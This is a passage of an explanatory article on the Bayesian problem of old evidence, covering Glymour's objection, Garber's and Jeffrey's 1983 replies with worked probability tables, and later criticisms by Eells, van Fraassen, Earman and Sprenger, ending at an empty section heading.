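# Richard Jeffrey's reply to the problem of old evidence

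## Glymour's problem and Garber's proposal, 1980 to 1983

The problem of old evidence is a difficulty for Bayesian accounts of science, which represent a person's opinions as probabilities and treat learning as a change in those probabilities. Scientists often defend a new theory with facts that were known before it existed, but on the simplest Bayesian account such facts cannot support the theory. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour pressed this objection in 1980. Two Bayesian philosophers, Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1983 that confidence rises in these cases because someone makes a logical discovery, that the theory entails the known fact. Garber showed how to represent that discovery as learning, and Jeffrey worked out when it supports the theory.

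A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a person is in a proposition, and P(A) is the degree of belief in A. Bayesians want these numbers to be coherent, which means they obey the axioms of probability. If they do, no set of bets based on them loses in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of incoherence. Someone who believes A to degree 0.75 and not-A to degree 0.30 will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so this person spends $105 to get $100 back whether or not A is true.

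Conditioning is the standard rule for revising one's beliefs. A person who learns E for certain replaces each probability P(A) with the old conditional probability P(A|E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). This eliminates every possibility in which E is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. Evidence E confirms (or supports) a hypothesis H for a person when P(H|E) is greater than P(H). If H entails E, learning E raises the probability of H, provided the person was unsure of E and gave H a probability above 0 to begin with. For example, if P(H) is 0.2 and P(E) is 0.5, learning E eliminates half of the total probability but no case in which H is true, so the probability of H rises to 0.4.

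### The argument from Mercury

That account works well for predictions but badly for arguments from evidence that was already known, which Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, found throughout the history of science. Copernicus argued from observations that astronomers had made over millennia. Newton argued for universal gravitation from two of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were established before he published. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity from the orbit of Mercury.

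Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, slowly moves around the sun. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 seconds of arc of this motion per century, but about 45 seconds remained unexplained. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had discovered this discrepancy more than half a century before Einstein addressed it. As Janssen and Renn (2021) recount in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, Einstein told the Prussian Academy on 18 November 1915 that his new theory predicted an additional 43 seconds per century, within the observed gap of 45 ± 5 seconds. He called this "an important corroboration" of the theory and later said it had given him heart palpitations. Other physicists also found the argument very forceful, and Glymour conjectured that without it the British would not have sent their 1919 eclipse expedition.

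None of these people had just learned about Mercury. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, traces Einstein's own knowledge: he wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain the anomaly, and by 1913 he knew its size. Let H be general relativity and E the anomalous advance. By 1915 Einstein's P(E) was 1. But if E is certain, it is certain on the supposition of H as well, so P(E|H) is also 1 (as long as P(H) is not zero). Bayes' theorem then gives

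P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H).

Conditioning on old evidence E does not change the probability of H, so by the definition of confirmation, E does not support H. Glymour called this absurd, since old evidence clearly can confirm new theories.

The obvious escape is to say that nobody is ever completely certain of an astronomical measurement. It does not get far. If H entails E, then P(H|E) is P(H) divided by P(E), so with P(H) at 0.3 and P(E) at 0.99 the hypothesis climbs to 0.303. Jeffrey (1983), in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, proved the general version, which does not assume that H entails E: if the probability of not-E is below some small number ε, then P(H|E) and P(H) differ by less than ε. For the upper side, P(H) is at least P(H and E), so the gain P(H|E) − P(H) is at most

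P(H and E)/P(E) − P(H and E) = P(H|E) × P(not-E),

which cannot exceed P(not-E). For the lower side, H can lose at most the probability it had in the cases where E is false, and that is again no more than P(not-E). A fact that everybody accepts can therefore move a theory by only as much as the sliver of doubt that remains about the fact.

### Replies that Glymour rejected

Glymour discussed several defences that sympathetic philosophers had put to him and quickly dismissed three as red herrings. The first was the appeal to residual doubt. The second was that a theory does not entail the exact measured value of anything. Glymour replied that even if this is so, the theory may well entail that the value lies in a certain interval, which is what people believe anyway. The third was that an ideal Bayesian would have thought of every theory in advance. Glymour thought this beside the point, because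 Bayesians try to explain real scientific argument by supposing that good scientists are roughly ideal Bayesians, and real scientists do meet new theories.

Glymour gave the counterfactual reply more attention. On this view, one should use the degree of belief one would have had in E without knowing E, rather than one's actual degree of belief. People reason in a similar way about coins. If a coin lands heads twice and tails once in three flips, someone using this result to judge whether the coin is fair uses the result's probability before the flips, which is 3/8 for a fair coin, rather than its probability afterwards, which is 1.

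In the Mercury case, there is no single earlier degree of belief in E to go back to. Le Verrier computed the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb recomputed it around 1890 with new planetary masses and got a substantially larger figure. Both men had cut off an infinite series after its first terms without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. Eric Doolittle reached nearly Newcomb's value without assuming convergence, but not until 1912. Belief in E grew over decades, and Glymour noted that in other cases belief in the evidence may have risen, fallen and risen again.

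Inventing a value for P(E) also causes problems. One method is to estimate it from the rival theories available at the time, adding up each rival's probability times the probability of E if that rival is true. The sum should also include a term for the possibility that every rival is wrong, but it is hard to say how likely E would be in that case. Dropping the term makes the resulting probabilities incoherent. Suppose the rivals have a total probability of 0.5, and E has a probability of 0.2 if one of them is true, so the estimate of P(E) without the missing term is 0.1. A new theory H that excludes all the rivals, entails E and has probability 0.05 then rises to 0.5 given E. But by the same estimate the rivals rise to 1, which gives incompatible theories a combined probability of 1.5.

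Glymour constructed a version that avoids this. A person lowers their present degree of belief in E to what it would have been in the relevant historical period, keeps all probabilities conditional on E and on not-E fixed, and then conditions on E again. (This procedure requires E to be nearly, not strictly, certain, because the usual ratio leaves probabilities conditional on not-E undefined if E is strictly certain.) Glymour still did not believe that scientists reason this way. It is unclear which period is relevant, or whether a person would have had any definite degree of belief in E then. And if the procedure were the right account, one would have to condemn many scientific judgments because the people who made them had not studied enough history. These are good reasons to doubt that the counterfactual degree of belief is always available, but weaker reasons to think it irrelevant. The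 philosopher Colin Howson later defended the counterfactual reply at length.

### The entailment reply

The last defence that Glymour considered came from Garber, who had proposed it to him while the book was still in manuscript. An ideal Bayesian is a perfect logician, but actual people are not, and a hypothesis always has consequences that its users have not yet noticed. In 1915 nobody learned anything new about Mercury. Einstein did learn that general relativity entails the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Write H ⊢ E for the proposition that H implies E, and treat it as something a person can be unsure of. Old evidence then helps a new theory indirectly, provided that

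P(H | E and H ⊢ E and B) > P(H | E and B),

where B is whatever else the person takes for granted.

Glymour wrote that he believed this solution was "in a sense" the correct one, since what matters is the discovery of a logical or structural connection between evidence and theory. But he denied that the connection is bare entailment, for the reasons he had already given against the hypothetico-deductive account of confirmation, on which evidence supports a theory by being among its logical consequences. That account handles irrelevant additions badly. If H entails E, so does H joined to any unrelated claim, and it seems wrong that E should support the whole conjunction equally. The account also has trouble explaining why observations of a single planet bear on Kepler's first two laws but not on his third, which compares the periods and distances of two planets. Glymour thought the interesting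 work lay in describing the right structural relation, and that degrees of belief were at best a by-product of it.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, did not contest the point about structure. His symbol ⊢ can stand for entailment, for "E is a positive instance of H", or for the relation that Glymour favoured. He wanted to show that a Bayesian can learn that such a relation holds.

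Garber began by separating two problems that Glymour had treated as one. The historical problem is to explain how a scientist at work gains confidence in a theory by thinking about an old fact, as Einstein did with his equations. The ahistorical problem is to explain why the fact is still evidence for everyone since. Physicists today gain no further confidence in general relativity by recalling Mercury's orbit, yet the orbit is still good evidence for the theory, and the definition of confirmation should count it as evidence. Garber was willing to leave the ahistorical problem to some version of the counterfactual reply. That reply cannot solve the historical problem, because Einstein's confidence really rose, and saying what would have happened to it under other circumstances does not explain the rise.

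Garber also pointed out that Glymour's conclusion is sometimes right. If someone builds a hypothesis H to account for E, and knows from the start that it does, then E should not raise the probability of H later, because H's initial probability already takes E into account. The puzzling cases are those in which someone proposes H without E in mind and later finds that H entails E.

### Learning a logical truth

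A standard Bayesian agent cannot discover, after first considering a hypothesis, that it entails a known fact. A logical truth holds in every possible state of the world, so anyone who bets against it is certain to lose. Coherence therefore seems to require certainty about every logical truth, including entailments. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. An omniscient agent sees at once which known facts a new hypothesis entails and sets its initial probability accordingly, which makes every hypothesis like one built to fit the evidence. Garber concluded that logical omniscience generates the historical problem. He also thought the idealisation odd, because it should be no more irrational to be ignorant of the smallest prime above a million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

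One existing way to relax it was the "evolving probability" model, which the statistician I. J. Good had suggested and Jeffrey had also proposed in a short 1978 note. On this model, a person who learns that H entails E sets P(E|H) to 1 and then adjusts other opinions until they are coherent again. Garber raised three objections. First, the model does not determine how P(H) should change. If P(H) is 0.4 and P(H and E) is 0.3, one can make P(E|H) equal 1 by lowering P(H) to 0.3, raising P(H and E) to 0.4, or raising both to 0.5. Second, the model applies different rules to logical and empirical learning. The third objection is fatal here because it concerns exactly the cases that raised the problem. When E is old evidence, P(E|H) is already 1, so discovering that H entails E requires no change.

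Garber preferred to let people condition on H ⊢ E as they would on any other new information. This changes their other probabilities only if P(H ⊢ E) is less than 1 beforehand, so he had to show that such a probability can be coherent. His answer depends on what counts as a possible state of the world. Some Bayesians imagine a single ideal language that can express all of science, mathematics and logic, and they take the possible states to be the logically possible ones. Garber thought no such language was available. He compared his own kind of Bayesianism to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand.

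The Mercury example needs only three sentences, H, E, and H ⊢ E. The formalism treats each as an unanalysed whole, just as it ignores the physics inside H. There are then eight possible states, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. H ⊢ E is false in four of them, so a bet against it can win, and a person can coherently give it any probability. The meaning of H ⊢ E matters only outside the formalism, when the person decides how likely the entailment is or checks whether it holds.

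This might look like a trick, since an unanalysed sentence could mean anything. Garber therefore required it to behave like an implication in one respect. Anyone who accepts H, and accepts that H implies E, should accept E. In probabilities:

(K*) P(H and H ⊢ E) = P(H and E and H ⊢ E).

This is the modus ponens condition, named after the rule of inference that leads from "H" and "if H then E" to "E". It gives zero probability to the one state in which H is true and implies E while E is false. Several sensible results follow, for example that anyone certain that H implies E must be certain of E given H, and that a hypothesis known to imply two contradictory things gets probability zero. Garber admitted that the condition does not fix the meaning of H ⊢ E, since reading it as "H and E" would also satisfy the condition, and Bas van Fraassen later attacked the condition itself. In the old-evidence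 case, the condition constrains very little for the particular E in question, because once P(E) is 1, every state in which E is false already has probability zero.

Garber then proved that the modus ponens condition does not reintroduce logical omniscience, since some coherent probability assignments satisfy it and leave nearly every entailment uncertain. However, the assignments he constructed for that proof make no fact certain except tautologies, so they cannot represent someone who is sure about Mercury. Garber answered Glymour with a further theorem. For any probabilities of H and H ⊢ E strictly between 0 and 1, leaving aside a few degenerate cases such as a contradictory E, infinitely many coherent assignments have those values, satisfy the modus ponens condition, make P(E) equal to 1, and make P(H | H ⊢ E) greater than P(H).

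The proof is a matter of filling in four boxes. Since E is certain, only four of the eight states have any probability. In Garber's example H and H ⊢ E each have probability 0.4, and they are true together with probability 0.3:

| | H ⊢ E true | H ⊢ E false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the person learns that H entails E, they rule out the states in the right-hand column. The remaining states have a total probability of 0.4, of which 0.3 belongs to H, so the probability of H rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. E is certain both before and after the discovery. If H and H ⊢ E were independent, their joint probability would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the discovery would leave the probability of H unchanged. If the joint probability is above 0.16, up to the maximum of 0.4, the discovery raises the probability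 of H.

Garber said in a note that the same construction can also lower the probability of H. If H and the claim that H entails E each have probability 0.4, and their joint probability is 0.1, then discovering that H entails E lowers the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.25. Coherence and the modus ponens condition also permit this. So the theorem refutes the claim that a Bayesian cannot gain confidence in a theory from an old fact, but it gives no reason to think that Einstein, or anyone else, should have gained any.

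Garber acknowledged that, for each of Glymour's historical examples, one would still have to show that the scientists were at first unsure that H entailed E, that their prior opinions favoured H given H ⊢ E, and that discovering the entailment was what raised their confidence in H. He suspected that the cases would support him, and he reported that Glymour, in discussion, thought the Einstein case did.

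Later historical work supports him on the first item. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso did much the same calculation with a preliminary version of the theory. They first got 1,821 seconds of arc per century because of an error in the sun's mass; the correct figure for that theory was 18. Nobody could tell by inspection what such equations implied about Mercury. Einstein also kept working on the preliminary theory for two more years and, as Janssen and Renn observe, kept quiet about the 18 seconds. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was designing his equations to fit Mercury's orbit, although he had hoped since 1907 that his theory would explain it. Einstein's excitement in November 1915 fits the third item. The second is harder to check, because letters and manuscripts do not record conditional probabilities.

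Garber could only restate the general question of when learning that H entails E should raise the probability of H. It does so exactly when the person thinks the entailment is more likely if H is true than if H is false. In his example, these probabilities are 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. He remarked that there is no reason to expect any such difference when H is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws. He had looked for a general and informative description of the cases in which one should always expect the first probability to be higher, but had not found one. Jeffrey tried to provide one in the same volume.

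## Jeffrey's theorems on new explanation, 1983

Jeffrey spoke of the problem of new explanation because in these cases the fact is old but the discovery that a hypothesis explains it is new. He accepted Garber's proposal that a person can condition on H ⊢ E, and looked for circumstances in which doing so must raise the probability of H. The philosophers David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore helped him find them.

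### Jeffrey's kind of Bayesianism

Glymour had defined a Bayesian as someone who revises beliefs by conditioning. Jeffrey wrote that he was not a Bayesian by that definition. He took the name from decision theory, where Bayes's rule is to choose whatever maximises expected utility. He thought conditioning is only sometimes right, because experience often doesn't supply a sentence to condition on.

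Jeffrey borrowed an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, but has no idea which. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound justifies the change. But the listener could not describe it in a sentence, or recognise the immensely long sentence if someone else wrote it out, and so has no proposition E to condition on.

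When there is such an E, conditioning on it is right if the person is now certain of E and the probability of every proposition given E has not changed. This follows from coherence. If E is now certain, the new P(H) equals the new P(H|E), which equals the old P(H|E) if the probabilities given E have not changed.

The listener to the recording keeps the same conditional probabilities but does not become certain which actor is reading. Suppose the listener thinks it 95% likely that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh if the reader is Olivier, who married her, and 5% likely if the reader is Gielgud. Hearing the voice gives the listener no reason to change either figure. The probability that the reader loved her therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. Philosophers now call this method of revision Jeffrey conditioning.

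Jeffrey also denied that a rational person needs an exact probability for everything. Someone who gives A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.8 must give "A and B" a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 to be coherent, but need not pick a value in that range. He therefore represented a state of belief as the set of all probability functions that fit the opinions the person holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions. When several people inquire together, the set contains all the functions they count as reasonable, and if two of them seriously disagree, the set includes both opinions. Evidence supports H when it raises the probability of H on every function in the set.

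Garber's existence theorem does not meet this standard, since it shows only that the probability of H rises on some functions, and on others it falls. Jeffrey was not worried that a perverse but coherent function could always spoil the unanimity. He thought people mostly make the judgments they do because it would be unthinkable to make others, just as city buses are not full of people in chain mail even though no law forbids wearing it.

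### Explaining a fact and merely implying it

Jeffrey started from Garber's result that learning that a hypothesis H implies evidence E raises the probability of H exactly when H seemed more likely to imply E if H was true than if it was false. He found this intuitive. Newton, for example, thought that universal gravitation ought to explain the tides if it was true and quite probably would not if it was false, so finding that it did explain them counted in its favour.

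The equivalence also shows when an implication counts against a theory. Suppose a theory of acupuncture turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the lengthening of light's wavelength as it climbs away from a massive body. A sensible theory of acupuncture would imply nothing about this, so the theory probably contradicts itself, since a contradiction implies everything. Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.2, and the chance of its implying the red shift is 0.01 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. The discovery then lowers its probability to 0.002/0.042, or about 0.05.

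But Jeffrey thought the equivalence left something out, because it holds whether E is a known fact or a wild guess. People say that H explains E, rather than merely implies it, because they already believe E, and this belief should affect how much the discovery supports H.

Jeffrey's proof about nearly certain evidence showed that conditioning on E as well hardly changes the probability of H. The same is true if the person conditions on H ⊢ E first, unless learning that H implies E makes them doubt E. So Jeffrey had to find another way for knowledge of E to matter.

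### Newton and the tides

Jeffrey's solution began with a conjecture about Newton. When Newton formulated his theory, he may not have known, for example, that the tide is greatest when the sun and moon line up with the earth and least when they stand at right angles. But he could still have thought that his theory ought to explain the truth about the tides, whatever that was, and he knew where to find people who could tell him. Jeffrey cited no letter or draft to support this conjecture, but his logical point does not depend on it, because anyone can believe, doubt or hope that a theory implies the truth about some subject without knowing what the truth is.

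Let X be a set of rival answers to a question, such as how the tides behave, exactly one of which is true. Three propositions then describe how H might bear on the question:

- S: H implies some answer in X.
- T: H implies the true answer.
- F: H implies a false answer and not the true one.

If S is true, then exactly one of T and F is true, so P(S) = P(T) + P(F). If H is true, it cannot imply a false answer, so F is false. Therefore P(H and S) = P(H and T), which is Garber's modus ponens condition applied to the answers in X.

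Lewis contributed the first theorem. Suppose a person is sure that H implies some answer in X, but not sure that it implies the true one. In other words, P(S) = 1 and P(T) is less than 1. Then learning T raises the probability of H. The proof is that if H is true, the answer it implies must be the true one, so P(T|H) = 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H|T) = P(H) × P(T|H) / P(T) = P(H) / P(T),

which is greater than P(H) as long as P(H) is above 0. If P(H) is 0.2 and P(T) is 0.4, learning T raises the probability of H to 0.5.

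T works here just like a successful prediction. The person knew that H implied something about the tides and that it might be wrong, and has now learned that it is right. Knowledge of E matters here because someone who works out that H implies E, but doesn't know whether E is true, does not yet know whether T is true.

Lewis's theorem fits Einstein's case. Let X be the possible figures for the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. Einstein's preliminary theory had already given a definite figure, though the wrong one. So in 1915 he had good reason to expect a definite figure from his new equations, but could not be sure it would be right.

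The theorem also accounts for theories built to yield a known fact. Jeffrey imagined a person who wants to make a hypothesis G look good by associating it with a known truth E, and so defines H as "E and G". H implies the true answer, but the person knew this from the start, so P(T) was already 1 and conditioning on T changes nothing. Since E is also certain, "E and G" is exactly as probable as G alone.

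### When the connection comes as a surprise

Etchemendy pointed out that Lewis's theorem does not cover a person who is surprised that H implies anything about the tides. Newton might never have thought that his theory had to explain them, and might have discovered by chance that it did. P(S) would then have been less than 1 beforehand, but the discovery could still have supported the theory.

Etchemendy therefore replaced Lewis's assumptions with weaker ones: the person has not ruled out F, and learning S would leave the probability of H unchanged. Normore then noticed that it is enough if learning S would not lower the probability of H. Jeffrey called the result the explanation theorem:

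If P(F) > 0 and P(H|S) ≥ P(H), then P(H|T) > P(H).

As before, this assumes that P(H) is above 0. The proof is one line:

P(H and T) = P(H and S) ≥ P(H) × P(S) > P(H) × P(T).

The equality is the modus ponens condition. The next step restates the assumption that learning S would not lower the probability of H. The last step holds because P(S) exceeds P(T) by P(F), which is positive. Dividing the first and last terms by P(T) gives the theorem.

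It works because learning T can be split into two stages, learning S and then learning that F is false. By assumption, learning S does not lower the probability of H. Ruling out F then raises that probability, because H is false whenever F is true. Lewis's theorem describes someone who has already learned S.

Both assumptions are inequalities, so a person does not need exact probabilities to satisfy them. If they hold on every probability function in the person's set, the probability of H rises on each, and T supports H in Jeffrey's sense. Jeffrey thought Newton satisfied both. Newton was not sure beforehand that his theory implied nothing false about the tides, and learning that it implied something about them would not have made him doubt the theory more. By contrast, learning that the acupuncture theory implied any value for the red shift would make most people doubt that theory.

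Here is an example in which the theorem applies. Suppose that P(H) is 0.2, P(S) is 0.5, P(H and S) and P(H and T) are both 0.1, and P(not-H and T) is 0.1. The other probabilities follow:

| | T: H implies the true answer | F: H implies a false answer | H implies no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| H false | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

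Learning S eliminates the column in which H implies no answer. The probability of H stays at 0.2, since 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Learning T also eliminates the column for F, which contains 0.3 of the probability for not-H and none for H. The probability of H rises to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.

Now suppose that P(H and S) and P(H and T) are only 0.02, and keep P(H), P(S) and P(not-H and T) as they were. This person thinks that H probably has no bearing on the question if it is true, as with the acupuncture theory:

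| | T: H implies the true answer | F: H implies a false answer | H implies no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| H false | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |

Learning S now lowers the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. Ruling out F then raises it to only 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17, so implying the truth has made H less probable than it was at the start.

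The condition on S is sufficient but not necessary. With the other three figures fixed, learning T leaves the probability of H unchanged when P(H and S) is 0.025. If P(H and S) is between 0.025 and 0.1, learning S alone would lower the probability of H, but learning T would still raise it.

### From the true answer to a known fact

Jeffrey also wanted to show what knowing the truth of E adds to knowing that H implies it. He came closer with another theorem: P(H|T) is greater than P(H|S) as long as P(F) is above 0, even if learning S would lower the probability of H. P(H and T) equals P(H and S), but P(T) is smaller than P(S), so P(H|T) is larger by a factor of P(S)/P(T). That factor is 2.5 in the first example and about 4.2 in the second. Even the person in the second example gives H a higher probability after learning that it implies the true answer than after learning only that it implies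 some answer.

Anyone who becomes certain of T also becomes certain of S, because T implies S. Jeffrey warned that this does not mean they should condition on S. His rule is that conditioning on S is right only if the probability of H given S stays the same, but in the first example, learning T raises it from 0.2 to 0.5.

Scientists usually discover T by discovering that H implies a particular fact E. Lewis pointed out that anyone certain that E is one of the answers in X, that H implies E, and that E is true must also be certain of T, because those three claims together imply T and a proposition is never more probable than something it implies. In Jeffrey's example, Newton already regarded E as a truth about the tides, so when he came to believe that his theory implied E, he came to believe that it implied the truth about the tides.

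This shows that the person becomes certain of T, but not that conditioning on T gives the right new probability for H. Someone who learns both that E is true and that H implies E has learned more than T, and the extra information might count for or against H. This problem does not arise if the person was already certain of E. In that case the true answer is certainly E, so T holds exactly when H implies E, and conditioning on T has the same effect as conditioning on H ⊢ E.

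Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, follows John Earman's 1992 version in stating the theorem for the case where P(E) is 1 and X contains only two answers, E and not-E. S is the proposition that either H implies E or H implies not-E, and F is the proposition that H implies not-E. Suppose the person thinks H might imply either answer, but not both, and that learning S would not make H less probable. Then discovering that H implies E must raise the probability of H.

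Sprenger considers the assumptions plausible, apart from the condition on S. The strength of the result therefore depends on the assumption that learning S would not make H less probable, which Earman had already criticised.

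## Objections to conditioning on an entailment, and the repairs, 1985 to 2025

Earman's criticism of the condition on S was one of several objections to the 1983 accounts. The earlier objections concerned Garber's model, on which Jeffrey's theorems depend.

### Which problem logical learning solves

Ellery Eells first separated several problems of old evidence in 1985. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), he developed the division by asking whether a scientist learned E before or after formulating H, and whether the scientist designed H to explain E.

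If the scientist formulated H first, then learning E raised the probability of H at the time. It cannot do so again, but E still seems to be evidence for H. Eells proposed that E is evidence for H, for a given person, if learning E once raised that person's confidence in H. Whether E counts for H then depends on the order in which the person learned the evidence. Suppose the probability of H is initially 0.5, and is 0.7 given E, 0.9 given a second fact D, and 0.8 given both. Someone who learns E first counts it in favour of H, but someone who already knows D counts it against H. For those who dislike this result, Eells offered a test that the philosopher Brian Skyrms had suggested to him, which starts from the initial probabilities and compares the effect of all the evidence with the effect of all of it except E. By this test, E counts against H in either order.

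Eells thought that if the scientist knew E first and designed H to explain it, E gives H no support, and any support must come from virtues such as simplicity. Logical learning is needed only when the scientist knew E first and did not design H to explain it. Eells accepted that in this case the discovery that H implies E can raise the probability of H, and that the discovery remains evidence for H afterwards. But as Sprenger points out, on this account the discovery, rather than E, raised the probability of H. Eells's definition therefore makes the discovery evidence for H, but does not explain whether E itself is evidence for H.

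Eells also thought that Garber had relaxed logical omniscience in the wrong place. In Garber's local language, a person must be certain of every tautology built from its sentences, including some that nobody could recognise, but may doubt "every planet is a planet" if it enters the language as an unanalysed sentence. Worse, a person might have to be certain of "if A then B" because of its logical form, yet be free to doubt H ⊢ E, even though H and E have the same form as A and B when written out in full.

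The best reply is that Garber's language is meant for one problem at a time. If it contains only H, E and H ⊢ E, a person can check any compound of them, however long, against eight possible states. So the objection does little harm to the Mercury example, but it shows that Garber had no general theory of how much logic a rational person must know. Eells found the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 alternative too weak, because it asks only that people not be aware of any incoherence in their opinions. Eells suggested that whether a person must know a logical fact should depend on how complex the fact is, but he did not construct a measure of complexity.

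### Does "⊢" mean implication?

Bas van Fraassen first wrote up his criticism after reading Jeffrey's manuscript, but put it aside when neither Jeffrey nor Garber seemed impressed. The published version, *The problem of old evidence* (van Fraassen 1988), describes a stubborn Bayesian who insists that a scientist whose confidence rises must have conditioned on something, and who names this unknown something "H ⊢ E". Naming it would not solve the problem. Garber's proposal is better only because he identifies the proposition as "H implies E", so he needs to show that this reading of his symbol is justified.

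The modus ponens condition is not enough to single out entailment, since, as Garber had admitted, "H and E" satisfies it too. Van Fraassen added that some other readings Garber allowed, such as "E is a positive instance of H", violate the condition. For example, measurements of a gas's pressure, volume and temperature can be a positive instance of the gas law, but the law could be true even if those measurements were false, since it does not determine the pressure or volume.

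Van Fraassen then tried to add a probabilistic counterpart to conditional proof, the natural partner of modus ponens in logic. Conditional proof lets anyone who can derive E from the assumption H conclude that H implies E. The probabilistic version might say that if E is certain given H, on a person's present probabilities and on every alternative in some suitable class, then H ⊢ E has probability 1. The obvious class contains all the opinions that the person could reach by further learning. But neither conditioning nor Jeffrey conditioning raises a probability from zero, so once E is certain, it stays certain on every alternative. The rule then makes H ⊢ E certain too, which leaves no entailment to discover in the Mercury case.

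He also proved that with this class of alternatives, H ⊢ E always has the same probability as "it is not the case that H is true and E is false", which logicians call the material conditional:

- By modus ponens, H ⊢ E has no probability in the cases where H is true and E is false. So it cannot be more probable than the material conditional.
- Now suppose the person conditions on the material conditional. "H and not-E" then has probability zero and keeps it whatever the person learns later, so the rule gives H ⊢ E probability 1. H ⊢ E is therefore certain given the material conditional, and cannot be less probable than it.

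The solution is to include alternatives on which E is uncertain, such as the opinions the person might have had without knowing E. This brings back the counterfactual probabilities that Garber wanted to avoid in explaining Einstein's rise in confidence. Van Fraassen doubted that anyone could say what those probabilities were. Astronomers could have missed Mercury's anomaly only if nineteenth-century science had been very different, and scientists might then not have taken Einstein seriously or seen what his theory implied about the planets.

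Garber can reply that the meaning of H ⊢ E comes from outside the formalism, from what a scientist would accept as establishing it. Einstein did not count his knowledge of Mercury's orbit as a derivation of that orbit from his equations. Conditional proof in logic does not let knowledge of E count as a derivation either, since the derivation may use H but not an independent report that E is true. Van Fraassen's rule does not distinguish between being certain of E and having derived it. His theorem therefore shows that one cannot define implication by what a person is certain of now and could become certain of later, but not that a person who is certain of E must be certain that H implies it.

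The drawback of this reply is that the formalism then gives no reason to prefer "H implies E" to other readings that satisfy the modus ponens condition, so the reason has to come from the history of what the scientist worked out. Van Fraassen agreed that people gain confidence when they realise that a hypothesis fits something they already believed. He thought this was a general problem about imperfect understanding of one's own words, not one specific to science.

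### Earman and the condition on S

In 1992 the philosopher of physics John Earman gave a version of Jeffrey's theorem which assumes that learning that H implies either E or not-E would not lower the probability of H. Eells and Earman both noticed that this condition fails for some theories that are already probable. Suppose that P(H) is 0.6, and that someone with no idea what H implies gives H ⊢ E and H ⊢ not-E probability 0.05 each. Since E is certain, H must be false if it implies not-E. Learning that H implies one or the other therefore lowers the probability of H to at most 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. When the two implications are equally probable, the condition can hold only if P(H) is 0.5 or less and learning that H implies E at least doubles it. Sprenger calls this restriction ad hoc, because probable theories should also be able to gain support from old evidence.

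But equal probabilities are less neutral than they look. Someone who is 0.6 confident in H, and would remain so after learning that H implies an answer, must be at least 0.6 confident that the answer is right. The person in the example would count it against H if H implied any answer. Learning that H implies E can still support H. If H ⊢ E has probability 0.05, and the conjunction of H and H ⊢ E has probability 0.04, then learning that H implies one answer or the other lowers the probability of H to 0.4, but learning that it implies E raises it to 0.8. Eells imagined such an investigator, who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise consequences for Mercury but doubts that these will match the observations. A match would impress this investigator greatly. The theorem therefore covers too few cases, but the calculation does not show that it is wrong about the cases it covers.

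Sprenger mainly objects that Jeffrey confused a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. A theory that makes predictions about the tides is worth developing, but the more it predicts, the more ways it can be false. This is right as a general warning, but the condition requires only that H be at least as likely to bear on the question if it is true as if it is false. That seems reasonable for gravitation and the tides, since a true theory of gravitation ought to make predictions about them.

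The first theorem in Jeffrey's paper avoids the condition by assuming certainty that H implies some answer. Earman objected that this assumption does not fit Einstein, whose November 1915 paper gave an incomplete explanation. Einstein had found a solution to his equations but, as he noted, had not proved that it was the only one for the relevant boundary conditions.

Near-certainty is often enough, though. Suppose P(H) is 0.3, and H implies some answer with probability 0.95 and the right one with probability 0.5. At most 0.05 of H's probability can lie where H implies no answer, so at least 0.25 lies where it implies the right one. Learning that H implies the right answer then raises the probability of H to at least 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Earman's point does suggest that Einstein became more confident of the entailment in 1915 without becoming certain of it. In that case, Jeffrey conditioning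 describes the change better than ordinary conditioning.

Earman's own replacement for the condition on S was

P(H | H ⊢ E) > P(H | H implies neither E nor not-E).

The result follows because P(H) is a weighted average of H's probability in three cases: H implies E, H implies not-E, or H implies neither. H has probability zero in the second case and, by assumption, is less probable in the third than in the first. So its probability in the first case must be higher than P(H). Sprenger objects that this argument begs the question, since the assumption is so close to the conclusion. Eells had considered a similar inequality and thought it led almost "back to square one". He concluded that no single condition could always justify the rise in H's probability, and that philosophers should study particular historical cases instead.

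### From entailment to explanation

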